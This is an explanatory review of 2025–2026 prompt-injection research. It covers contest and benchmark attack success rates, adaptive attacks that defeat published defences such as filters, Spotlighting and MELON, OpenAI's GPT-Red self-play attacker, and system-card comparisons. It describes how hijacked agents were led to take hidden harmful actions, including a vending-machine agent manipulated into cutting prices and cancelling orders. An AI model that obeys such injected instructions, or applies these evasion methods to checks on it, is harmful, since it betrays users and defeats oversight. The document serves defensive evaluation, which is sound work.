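Some attacks worked across scenarios and models with almost no changes. The researchers converted the successful texts into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when texts are similar, and grouped the near neighbours. The largest group contained 63 nearly identical texts, all by one participant, which succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Each text presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controlling rules. The nine models came from several companies, so their shared weakness probably comes from something common to how companies train models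 to follow instructions, and fixing one model would leave the others exposed.

Blocking this family alone would not have stopped most attacks either. The researchers sorted all the attempts into 27 kinds of strategy, whose average success rates ranged only from 1.6% to 4.3%, with most between 3% and 4%.

### Why the rates are an upper bound, and for whom

Participants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They saw the whole conversation before they wrote anything, knew which action to aim for and could see which tools the agent had used. Gray Swan also asked the AI companies to switch off any separate filters that screen for attacks. Most models ran without the step-by-step reasoning that many can do before they answer. The effect of reasoning is unclear. When the researchers reran the sampled attacks on Kimi K2, 30% succeeded with reasoning and 35% without it, but Gemini 2.5 Pro,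 which ran with reasoning on, had the highest attack success rate in the contest.

Because of these advantages, Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. The bound makes sense for attackers of similar skill working under harder conditions, but a more skilled attacker might exceed it. Some of the rules also kept the rates down. Participants couldn't build up an attack over several turns, and an attack usually counted as a failure if the agent did harm but admitted it.

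The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the rates, because participants chose their own targets and the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. Most models still faced between 130 and 160 different people, who did not know which model they were attacking, and models with more attackers did not have clearly higher rates. Anthropic, whose models ranked best, proposed the contest and commented on its design. The hidden model names and the automatic action check limit how much its involvement could have influenced the result.

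Even a 0.5% success rate is a concern, mainly because attackers can reuse what works. At that rate, participants needed about 200 attempts on average for each success against Opus 4.5. But when the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models they had originally worked against, at least half worked again. An attacker who sends a proven text to thousands of mailboxes therefore has much better odds than 0.5%. Dziemian argues that the rate is a serious risk because a deployed agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. That is a weaker reason, since nearly all of those inputs are harmless and the rate applies only to the few that contain an attack.

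Attackers with less information may succeed far less often. Fernando Irarrázaval challenged the public to send emails that would extract a secret from a test assistant he ran on OpenClaw, the agent software that Cline's intruder installed. Willison (2026) reports that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, all of which failed. The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model than any in the Arena, and its system prompt forbade it to reveal credentials or run commands in response to an email. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate above 0.05% is unlikely, but only for similar attackers with the same goal. Willison warns that someone with a more sophisticated approach could still succeed.

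### Why INFUSE found a much higher rate

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) obtained very different figures in *INFUSE*. They wrote 56 attacks and planted them in files, settings and other material that agents encounter during 40 computing tasks, such as fixing a bug or setting up software. They tested 19 models without defences, in 26,220 runs in total. On average across the models, an AI judge found the agent compromised in 19.6% of runs.

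| | Arena | INFUSE | Irarrázaval's email challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Written and revised by 464 people | 56 fixed texts | Emails from about 2,000 people |
| Agents | 13 models, one turn each | 19 models, up to 60 steps at a command line | One assistant |
| What counts as success | The harmful action, usually hidden from the user | Any compliance, even partial, hidden or not | Leaking the secret |
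| Success rate | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, by model | 3.2% to 41.9% of runs, by model | None of 6,000 attempts |

The choice of models explains only part of the gap between the Arena and INFUSE. Nguyen and colleagues included several old or small models, but some models appeared in both tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 1.3% in the Arena and 8.4% in INFUSE. OpenAI's GPT-5 took the harmful action in at most 3% of attempts in the Arena, whether or not it hid the action, while the INFUSE judge found it compromised in 26.3% of runs. The higher rates in INFUSE may seem odd, because its texts never changed, while people in the Arena could improve their attacks.

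One reason is that INFUSE counts an agent as compromised if it starts to act on the injected instruction, even if it never finishes. When Nguyen and colleagues used automatic checks for concrete traces, such as an altered file, the average fell to 15.4%. The Arena's total also includes every rough draft of an attack, while INFUSE's includes only finished attacks. The longer tasks may also have made harmful instructions easier to mistake for part of the job. GPT-5 often treated them as necessary steps and carried them out alongside the user's request, which it completed in 94.3% of the attacked runs.

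The software around the model made a large difference. Nguyen and colleagues ran every model in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple program that lets the model issue one command at a time. They then repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. With the same model, task and attack, only 22.4% succeeded again. The researchers did not repeat the attacks that had failed in Mini-SWE-Agent, some of which might have worked in the other programs, so the result doesn't show that the commercial products are about four times safer.

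Nguyen and colleagues told five models to follow only the user's original request and repeated this instruction after every step. On tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable to them, this cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. Two off-the-shelf safety classifiers reduced it only to about 44%. These results apply only to static attacks.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give two conditions for a fair comparison of success rates. The rates must estimate the same quantity, which those from the Arena and INFUSE do not, and the judge must measure that quantity accurately. Suppose that a share α of attacks truly succeed. The judge recognises a share t of the real successes and wrongly reports a share f of the failures as successes. The expected measured rate is then

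tα + f(1 − α).

In one of their examples, attacks on two systems each succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. But the measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. A judge with the same overall accuracy on two systems can therefore still give a misleading comparison between them.

INFUSE's judge, the older model GPT-4o-mini, missed 24 of the 60 runs that human reviewers considered compromised in a sample that deliberately included many disputed cases. However, the ranking of models barely changed when two models from other companies judged the same runs. The cost limit on each run also distorted the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating this as resistance, because the limit cut its runs short.

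The effort behind the attacks can matter more than any of these differences. CAISI showed this in January 2025 in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which tested an agent based on a now outdated 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time in a simulated office. Red-teamers then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% within 25.

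A collection of successful attacks also becomes less informative as developers train newer models. In March 2026, Dziemian announced that Gray Swan therefore planned to repeat the Arena every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail on fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the Arena, but that AI attackers that adapt to their target can still hijack models that had seemed robust.

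## Twelve published defences retested against adaptive attackers

CAISI's red-teamers succeeded far more often once they wrote new attacks for the agent they were testing. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of test to twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, and presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

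### How the defences work

Three of the twelve are prompting defences, which change the text around a request without changing the model itself. Spotlighting marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text and tells the model which part to follow. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content so that the model still follows it. RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, adds protective text that an automated search found to work against known attacks.

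Another three defences train the model on collected or generated examples of attacks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train it to ignore injections, and Circuit Breakers trains it to refuse jailbreaks. Their developers hope that the model will generalise to attacks that were not in the training data.

PromptGuard, PIGuard, Google's Model Armor and Protect AI's detector are safety classifiers, or filters. They appeal to developers because they can be added without changing the main model.

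The last two defences use hidden checks, which depend on something the attacker doesn't know. Data Sentinel passes incoming text to a detector model with an instruction to ignore the text and repeat a secret key. If the detector doesn't repeat the key, the text has probably taken control of it, and Data Sentinel flags the text. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the content the tools returned. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to book a meeting and it tries to forward her invoices. If it also tries to forward them in the second run, the instruction must have come from an email the tools returned and not from Ana, so MELON raises an alarm.

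### Four kinds of attacker

For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose from four kinds of attack the ones they expected to work best. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes to a text would bring its output closer to the attacker's goal. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for the ones that work. In search, a language model revises earlier attempts based on how the defended system responded. The fourth kind came from people, more than 500 of whom entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

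The researchers tested eight of the ten injection defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks with simulated tools such as email and chat. They used the fixed attack text that comes with AgentDojo as the static attack. The search attacker had up to 800 tries at each of 80 scenarios. The table gives one example of each kind of defence, with the undefended models for comparison.

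| Defence | Model | Static attack | Search attack | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (prompting) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON (hidden check) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| None | Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 57% |
| MetaSecAlign (training) | Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 96% | 73% |

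MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a static rate of 2%. When the researchers combined Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, the static rate was 1%, but search raised it to 99%. On Gemini, Spotlighting made almost no difference to either attack.

The other results were similar. Reinforcement-learning attacks succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and 98% of the time against RPO. The three filters other than PIGuard failed in at least 90% of scenarios on Gemini. Data Sentinel was measured slightly differently, by how accurately the model performed a task the attacker chose. That accuracy exceeded 80%, about the same as with no defence, and the attack evaded Data Sentinel's check every time.

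Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about the defence, because some of the texts it tried happened to work only in the first run. With full knowledge of MELON, it succeeded in 95%.

OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was more resistant. The search attack succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios with no defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger search budget would raise these rates too, but they did not test this.

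### What the human contest added

The contest and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. Participants collectively succeeded in all 29, while search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than search. The advantage of a contest therefore seems to come more from the variety of its participants than from the skill of a typical one.

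Participants did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls after each attempt, which an outsider emailing Ana could not do. Nasr and colleagues conclude that developers can't yet rely on automated attacks alone to find a defence's weaknesses.

### Why a static test misleads

Developers have often already seen the attacks used in a static test, or trained their defence on similar ones, so a good score may mean only that the defence works against familiar attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with a new attack.

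A low success rate for a static attack may be due to the model rather than the defence. AgentDojo's static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without protection, so any defence tested against it on that model would appear perfect. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found that the attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, suspect that developers have trained recent models on well-known attack texts.

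Researchers working on image classifiers learned this lesson earlier. An adversarial example is an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Attackers usually find one by following the gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year. Seven made the gradient useless, deliberately or by accident, so standard attacks failed even though adversarial examples still existed. Attacks that approximated a usable gradient broke one of the seven partially and the other six completely, leaving those six with an accuracy of 9% or less on the altered images.

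After that, researchers who proposed a defence were expected to attack it themselves. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more published defences whose developers had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that attackers must carefully tune an adaptive attack to each defence. Developers may stop looking for weaknesses once their own attacks fail, even though an attacker would have every reason to continue.

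One of the methods Athalye and colleagues examined, adversarial training, did hold up in part, with an accuracy of 47% on altered images in a standard test. Ordinary training chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise the average error L over images x with correct labels y:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ; x, y) ].

Adversarial training minimises the error on the worst version of each image, where δ is any change from a permitted set Δ:

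minimise over θ: E[ max L(θ; x + δ, y) ], with the maximum over all δ in Δ.

The developer can only approximate the maximum, so they search for new attacks on the current model throughout training. Nasr and colleagues argue that the three training defences failed because they used attacks prepared in advance instead of searching for new ones. Some developers now train a language model against an attacker that learns alongside it.

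Adversarial training is only a partial solution, even for images. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it scales poorly to large models, does not protect against kinds of change not included in training, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The problem is harder for language models in at least one respect. Researchers can define Δ for an image as a small change to each pixel, but an attacker can write anything in an email.

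*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) describes adaptive testing of defences for web-browsing agents as limited in scope. It also cites an earlier study in which Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight injection defences they examined.

### How much the attackers' advantages matter

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker 800 tries, feedback after each one and a description of the defence, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Computer security researchers have also long assumed that the attacker knows how a system works. One objection is that few real attackers have all these advantages. Part of the jump in success rates from static to adaptive attacks does come from the number of tries, since the static attack used one text and the search could succeed with any of hundreds.

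Most successes came early, however. In the scenarios that search eventually broke on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of tries before the first success was 13 with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. Several of the filters are also public, so an attacker can test a text against a copy before sending anything to the target.

Another reply is that a defence can be worth having even if a determined attacker can defeat it. Nasr and colleagues accept this for filters, which stop some unsophisticated attacks. Judging by the medians, PIGuard made a successful attack take a few times more effort, and it stopped 29% of the searches altogether. But the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%. A filter with a false alarm rate low enough for office use might stop fewer attacks.

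Ma and colleagues tested a weaker and perhaps more realistic attacker. It was not told which defence it faced, received only the success rate of each text, and had six rounds to improve. PIGuard's failure rate rose from zero to 28% on GPT-4o-mini, an old model, but only to 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 17% of the time when the user spelled out what to do, and 54% when the user let the content determine the action, as Ana did with her accountant's list of steps. In the second case an injection can pass for ordinary data, so a filter that looks for instructions has little to detect.

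He and colleagues adapted the search attack, gave it full knowledge of each defence and allowed it 200 tries on each of 61 scenarios. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 82% against MELON and from 5% to 52% against PIGuard. Against MetaSecAlign it rose only from 1.6% to 25%, far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues measured. The smaller budget can't explain most of this gap, because the median successful attack on MetaSecAlign in the earlier study took only 37 tries. The two teams used different scenarios and versions of the search, and the success rate of an adaptive attack evidently depends on such details.

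The same test included a new defence that He and colleagues had designed. Before each tool call, it reruns the agent with the untrusted content rewritten to weaken any instructions in it, and blocks the call if the agent no longer makes it. Search succeeded against this defence in only 7% to 10% of scenarios, and raising the budget to 500 tries on Gemini made no difference. That is a good result, but He and colleagues were testing their own defence, as the designers of the thirteen image defences had.

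Attack success also varies by model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested two automated methods on 80 AgentDojo scenarios without added defences. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, a gradient-based attack succeeded 24% of the time and a search by a language model succeeded 45% of the time. The gradient-based attack worked about as well when random changes replaced the gradient. On GPT-5, the search succeeded only about 5% of the time. Gradient-based attacks developed on Qwen3-4B worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 often asked the user a question instead of acting, which stopped the attack.

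The 5% is a rate per attempt. The best search broke 30% of the scenarios on GPT-5 at least once in four separate runs, which is a fairer comparison with the figures of Nasr and colleagues, who counted a scenario as broken after one success. The attacking model's ability also mattered. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5 Mini as the attacker, the success rate of texts meant to work across many tasks fell from 4.7% to 0.4% on GPT-5 and from 45% to 11% on Qwen3-4B. Low rates on a new model may therefore rise as attackers improve, and by late 2026 Google DeepMind had built considerably stronger attackers.

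### Defences that backfire

In the human contest, attacks on some agents succeeded more often with a defence than without it. With Spotlighting, the share of successful submissions rose from 29% to 44% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but fell from 11% to 3% against xAI's Grok 4. With Protect AI's filter, the share against a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 13% to 33%. A filter that only removes text is unlikely to make a model more likely to follow an attacker's instructions, so that increase probably reflects differences in who took part and how much practice they had. Each comparison also used only one scenario. Spotlighting could have a real effect, since it changes what the model processes.

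Zhu, Dong and colleagues found the same pattern under more controlled conditions in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (April 2026). They tested small open-weight models on 576 cases in a simulated bank, with fixed attacks. Without a defence, attackers hijacked Qwen-3-14B in 81.9% of cases. The rate was higher with each of the six defences, ranging from 83.0% with sandwiching to 88.7% with Spotlighting. The researchers think such defences can distract the agent. The increase with sandwiching was six cases and could easily be chance, but the increase with Spotlighting was 39, which is harder to attribute to chance. On the two other models for which they compared defences, the undefended rate was already above 97%, which left little room for an increase.

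Other results are mixed. In tests by He and colleagues, Spotlighting raised the average static rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 16.9% to 18.3% and slightly lowered it on Llama 3.3 70B. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) reports that three prompting defences helped inconsistently across four models, sometimes not at all. Attacks that still succeeded could remain just as well hidden from the user. Nguyen and colleagues, however, found that hardening the agent's instructions, also a prompting defence, worked better than any other single defence they tested. Its effect on agents' performance on ordinary work varied by model.

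## Models trained to resist injection, and their measured rates in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to resist injections, and the attack success rates they published for their newest models fell sharply in 2026. Whether the improvement carries over to unfamiliar attacks depends on what the developers trained the models on and how they tested them.

### Training on prepared attacks

In 2024, OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow an instruction hierarchy, using examples in which higher-ranked and lower-ranked instructions conflict. The related methods StruQ, SecAlign and MetaSecAlign focus on separating instructions from data.

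With StruQ, the software puts the user's instruction and any outside data in separate fields marked with reserved tokens. It deletes copies of those tokens from the data so that an outsider can't fake the start of an instruction field. Developers then train the model on examples in which the data field contains a stray instruction and the correct response ignores it. If Ana asks for a summary and the supplier's email contains a demand for her invoices, the correct response is the summary.

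SecAlign also trains on the wrong response. Each example pairs the summary with a response that obeys the email, and training makes the summary more probable relative to that response. MetaSecAlign applies a similar method to larger open-weight models. It resisted static attacks well, but the search attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against it in nearly every scenario.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained on a limited collection of prepared attacks quickly overfits to their patterns and remains vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which had learned the instruction hierarchy without a strong automated attacker, withstood only 5.2% of a set of direct injections that imitate the model's private reasoning. (Ye and colleagues, who studied how models confuse roles, discovered this kind of attack independently.)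 GPT-5.6, which trained on attacks by an attacking model called GPT-Red, withstood 95.9% of the same set. The comparison favours GPT-5.6, because GPT-Red also wrote the attacks in the test.

### An attacker that learns alongside the defender

OpenAI trained GPT-Red to find injections and uses it only internally. GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacking model and a defending model improve by competing with each other. As in adversarial training for images, the aim is to train the defender on the worst input an attacker could supply. Self-play uses the attacking model's best attempt as a substitute for that input.

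Each round of training starts with an ordinary task from OpenAI's collection, such as a web search, a coding job or a question about a mailbox. The software picks one place where an outsider could plausibly put text and gives the attacker a harmful goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data. The attacker drafts a text, tries it on the defender, examines the result and revises. Once it submits a final version, automatic checks reject it if it breaks the rules, for example by altering something an outsider couldn't reach. Otherwise the software inserts the text and the defender continues its task. The attacker earns a reward if the defender takes the harmful action, while the defender earns one if it ignores the injection and completes the user's request. The defender therefore can't succeed just by refusing to use outside content.

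OpenAI restricts GPT-Red to roughly what a real outsider could do. It can change only a single tool result or a few unprotected files, and it has a limited number of tries. But it often receives the probabilities that the defender assigned to each token, which gives it an advantage over any outsider.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red starting from GPT-5.5, using about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. They call it the largest documented safety training run. Since GPT-5.2, OpenAI had trained its production models on attacks generated by earlier, weaker attackers. The company described a similar approach for its browser agent in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

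### Why the attacks need variety

Self-play can fail if the two models adapt too closely to each other. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a single model alternate between attacking and defending. They argued that an attacker or defender trained in isolation overfits to its opponent's flaws.

In OpenAI's early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training a defender on thousands of variations of one attack does little to teach it a more general defence, so a larger collection can improve its score on familiar attacks and still leave it exposed to others. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against many defenders, including models that were already robust to different kinds of attack. No single approach works against all of them, so the attacker has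 to look for each one's particular weakness.

One test used an early attacker trained against nine fixed models. Many of the attacks it found for one model failed on the other eight, which suggests that it had tailored its attacks to each target. When the defender did not also learn, attackers improved mainly against that defender and did worse against others.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained defenders against either a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test its drafts, or an attacker that learned through self-play. The defenders trained through self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust to direct injections they had not trained on.

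### What GPT-Red achieved as an attacker

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios from the 2025 Arena, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of scenarios, against 13% for the human red-teamers, The Decoder reports. Much of GPT-Red's advantage comes from trial and error. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human red-teamers with a single text and did considerably better when it could test drafts on the target. The researchers caution that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

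GPT-Red's attacks also worked on a system in real use. Andon Labs had built an AI agent to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it also for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

### How much GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 improved

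Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half, to see whether its resistance would generalise. They also kept some sets of tasks out of its training, including all agentic coding. The share of these unfamiliar attacks that it resisted rose above 50% in every category and reached 89% in the best one. Its resistance did generalise, but some of the strongest attacks still worked often.

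In a repeat of the Arena exercise with GPT-Red as the attacker, each OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onwards resisted attacks better than the one before. Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6, which also withstood every human-written attack in the 2025 Arena dataset.

Results were less favourable on newer attacks from outside OpenAI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes a test with 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan competition. GPT-5.5 failed within 15 attempts in 20.8% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, failed in 20.0%. One possible reason for the small difference is that OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.5 on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. Another is that training against GPT-Red mostly improved resistance to the kinds of attack GPT-Red writes.

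The next model, GPT-6 Astra, improved on both kinds of test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, reports that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect attacks rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. On a larger set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, the failure rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards switched on, so training may not account for all of that gain.

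Other GPT-6 models improved less. In *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's October update, 鲍 reports that GPT-6 Sol withstood 97.13% of indirect injections and GPT-6 Luna 95.80%. Sol ran the paid version of ChatGPT and Luna ran the free one. If OpenAI used the same test for all three models, Sol failed about 14 times as often as Astra, and Luna did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

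Progress can also reverse between releases. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November, it adjusted how readily they refuse high-risk requests after finding that their resistance to jailbreaks had weakened (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Injection is a different problem from jailbreaks, but developers have the same reason to remeasure both with every release.

### Success within several attempts

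The published rates come from several benchmarks, and only figures from the same benchmark allow a comparison between models.

| Attacks | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's older Agent Red Teaming benchmark | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% within 1 attempt, 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| 1,130 Gray Swan attacks from early 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% within 1, 2.0% within 15 |
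| The same 1,130 attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% within 1, 20.0% within 15 |
| 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, including newer ones | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% within 15 |
| The same 1,810 attacks | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% within 15 |

GPT-5.6 Sol has rates of 20.0% and 27.0% on two sets of attacks that Gray Swan collected only months apart. Astra's 8.5% therefore can't be compared with Opus 5's 2.0%. The table also doesn't show how much Anthropic's models improved between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5. Anthropic retired the older benchmark because its models had reached nearly perfect scores on it.

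Opus 5 was the most robust model in the 1,130-attack test. Within 15 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 failed 2.6% of the time, Opus 4.8 failed 5.5% and Sonnet 5 failed 5.9%. The best model from another company, Muse Spark, failed 16.5% of the time. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards, so the test conditions probably didn't favour Claude in that respect. But the attacks were fixed texts, chosen because they worked on several models, and nobody adapted them to Opus 5.

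If every attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol independently had a 3.1% chance of success, the rate within 15 attempts would be

1 − 0.969¹⁵ = 37.6%.

The measured rate was 20.0%, because weaknesses cluster in some scenarios. Let pᵢ be the chance that one attempt succeeds in scenario i, and p̄ the average of these chances over all scenarios. Even if attempts within each scenario are independent,

average of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)ᵏ.

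For more than one attempt, the two sides are equal only if every scenario is equally vulnerable. When the weaknesses are concentrated in some scenarios, further attempts mostly succeed where earlier ones already had, and the robust scenarios still resist them.

Both of Sol's measured rates fit a simple pattern in which about 22% of scenarios are vulnerable, each attempt on those has a 14% chance of success, and the rest are immune. In that case, 100 attempts would break only about 22% of scenarios, whereas the formula that assumes all scenarios are equally vulnerable gives 96%. Other patterns would fit as well, so the two rates are not enough to work out the rate for 100 attempts.

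For Opus 4.5, the measured success rate fell further below the formula's prediction as the number of attempts increased. From the single-attempt rate of 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% within 10 attempts and 99% within 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Even so, 100 attempts raised the success rate more than thirteenfold.

### Direct and indirect injection

Models resist direct injections much better than indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) noted this difference. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of its indirect ones, roughly 75 times the rate. For GPT-6 Astra, the rates were about 0.01% and 0.21%.

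Part of the difference may come from the tests. In OpenAI's direct tests, the system prompt usually sets a precise rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and the attacker writes a lower-ranked message that tries to make the model break it. The conflict is clear, and a program can check the result. The conflict is less clear when an agent processes an email, because the agent needs the facts in the email to do its job and must separate them from instructions that may look like part of the task. The 75-fold difference is therefore not an exact measure of how much safer one channel is than the other. Still, a low rate for direct injection is little reassurance to someone choosing a model for an agent, because agents mostly face indirect injection.

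### Rates by type of agent

The same model can also be robust in one kind of work and weak in another. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of 0% in a coding test in February 2026. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of scenarios. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. The two 200-attempt rates match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later test of the same kind, so each scenario changes the rate by about seven percentage points.

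Anthropic's July results for Opus 5 cover coding, computer-use and browser agents. Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that learns from earlier attempts, attacked the coding and computer-use agents. Professional red-teamers supplied the attacks for the browser test. The safeguards in the last column are probes, which inspect tool results for injections before the model acts on them. Anthropic used auto mode in the browser test, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. All the figures are for models that reason before they answer.

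| Type of agent | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% of attempts, 23 of 40 scenarios | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 improved greatly on its predecessor in all three tests. In the coding test, however, Gray Swan optimised Shade against earlier models and reused it on the new ones, so an attacker optimised against Opus 5 might succeed more often.

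The computer-use results are an extreme case of clustering, because all of the roughly 15 successes came in one of the 14 scenarios, where about 8% of attempts worked. If the overall 0.54% rate had applied evenly, the attacker would have broken about nine scenarios within 200 attempts at each. A developer could investigate the vulnerable scenario and perhaps restrict what the agent may do in it, but an attacker who found it first would need only about 13 tries on average to succeed.

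The ranking of models also changes from test to test. Mythos 5 was more robust than Sonnet 5 on the 1,130 Gray Swan attacks, but in the browser test without safeguards it failed in 29.7% of attempts, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5. The Gray Swan result would therefore have been a poor guide for choosing between them for a browser agent.

### Is injection in the browser nearly solved?

Anthropic's browser results are good evidence that models with added safeguards might resist prompt injection. With auto mode on, no attack worked on Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 in any of the 129 scenarios, and attacks worked on Opus 4.8 in only one. The models had not trained on these environments, and Anthropic selected scenarios in which the agent was certain to encounter the attack. Auto mode also helps because an attack has to get past both the probes and the classifier.

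The zero rate applies to the whole product, not the model alone. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 scenarios, at a rate of roughly 43% of attempts in those scenarios. A company that builds its own browser agent on the same model doesn't automatically get auto mode. Anthropic says that Claude Cowork, the product it used for the test, always runs with at least the probes, but the user may not have auto mode on. The test also doesn't measure how often auto mode blocks something the user wanted, which PIGuard's results showed can be a serious problem with sensitive filters.

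A result of zero also does not rule out failures. If 2.3% of similar scenarios were vulnerable, a sample of 129 would still have about a 5% chance of including no vulnerable ones.

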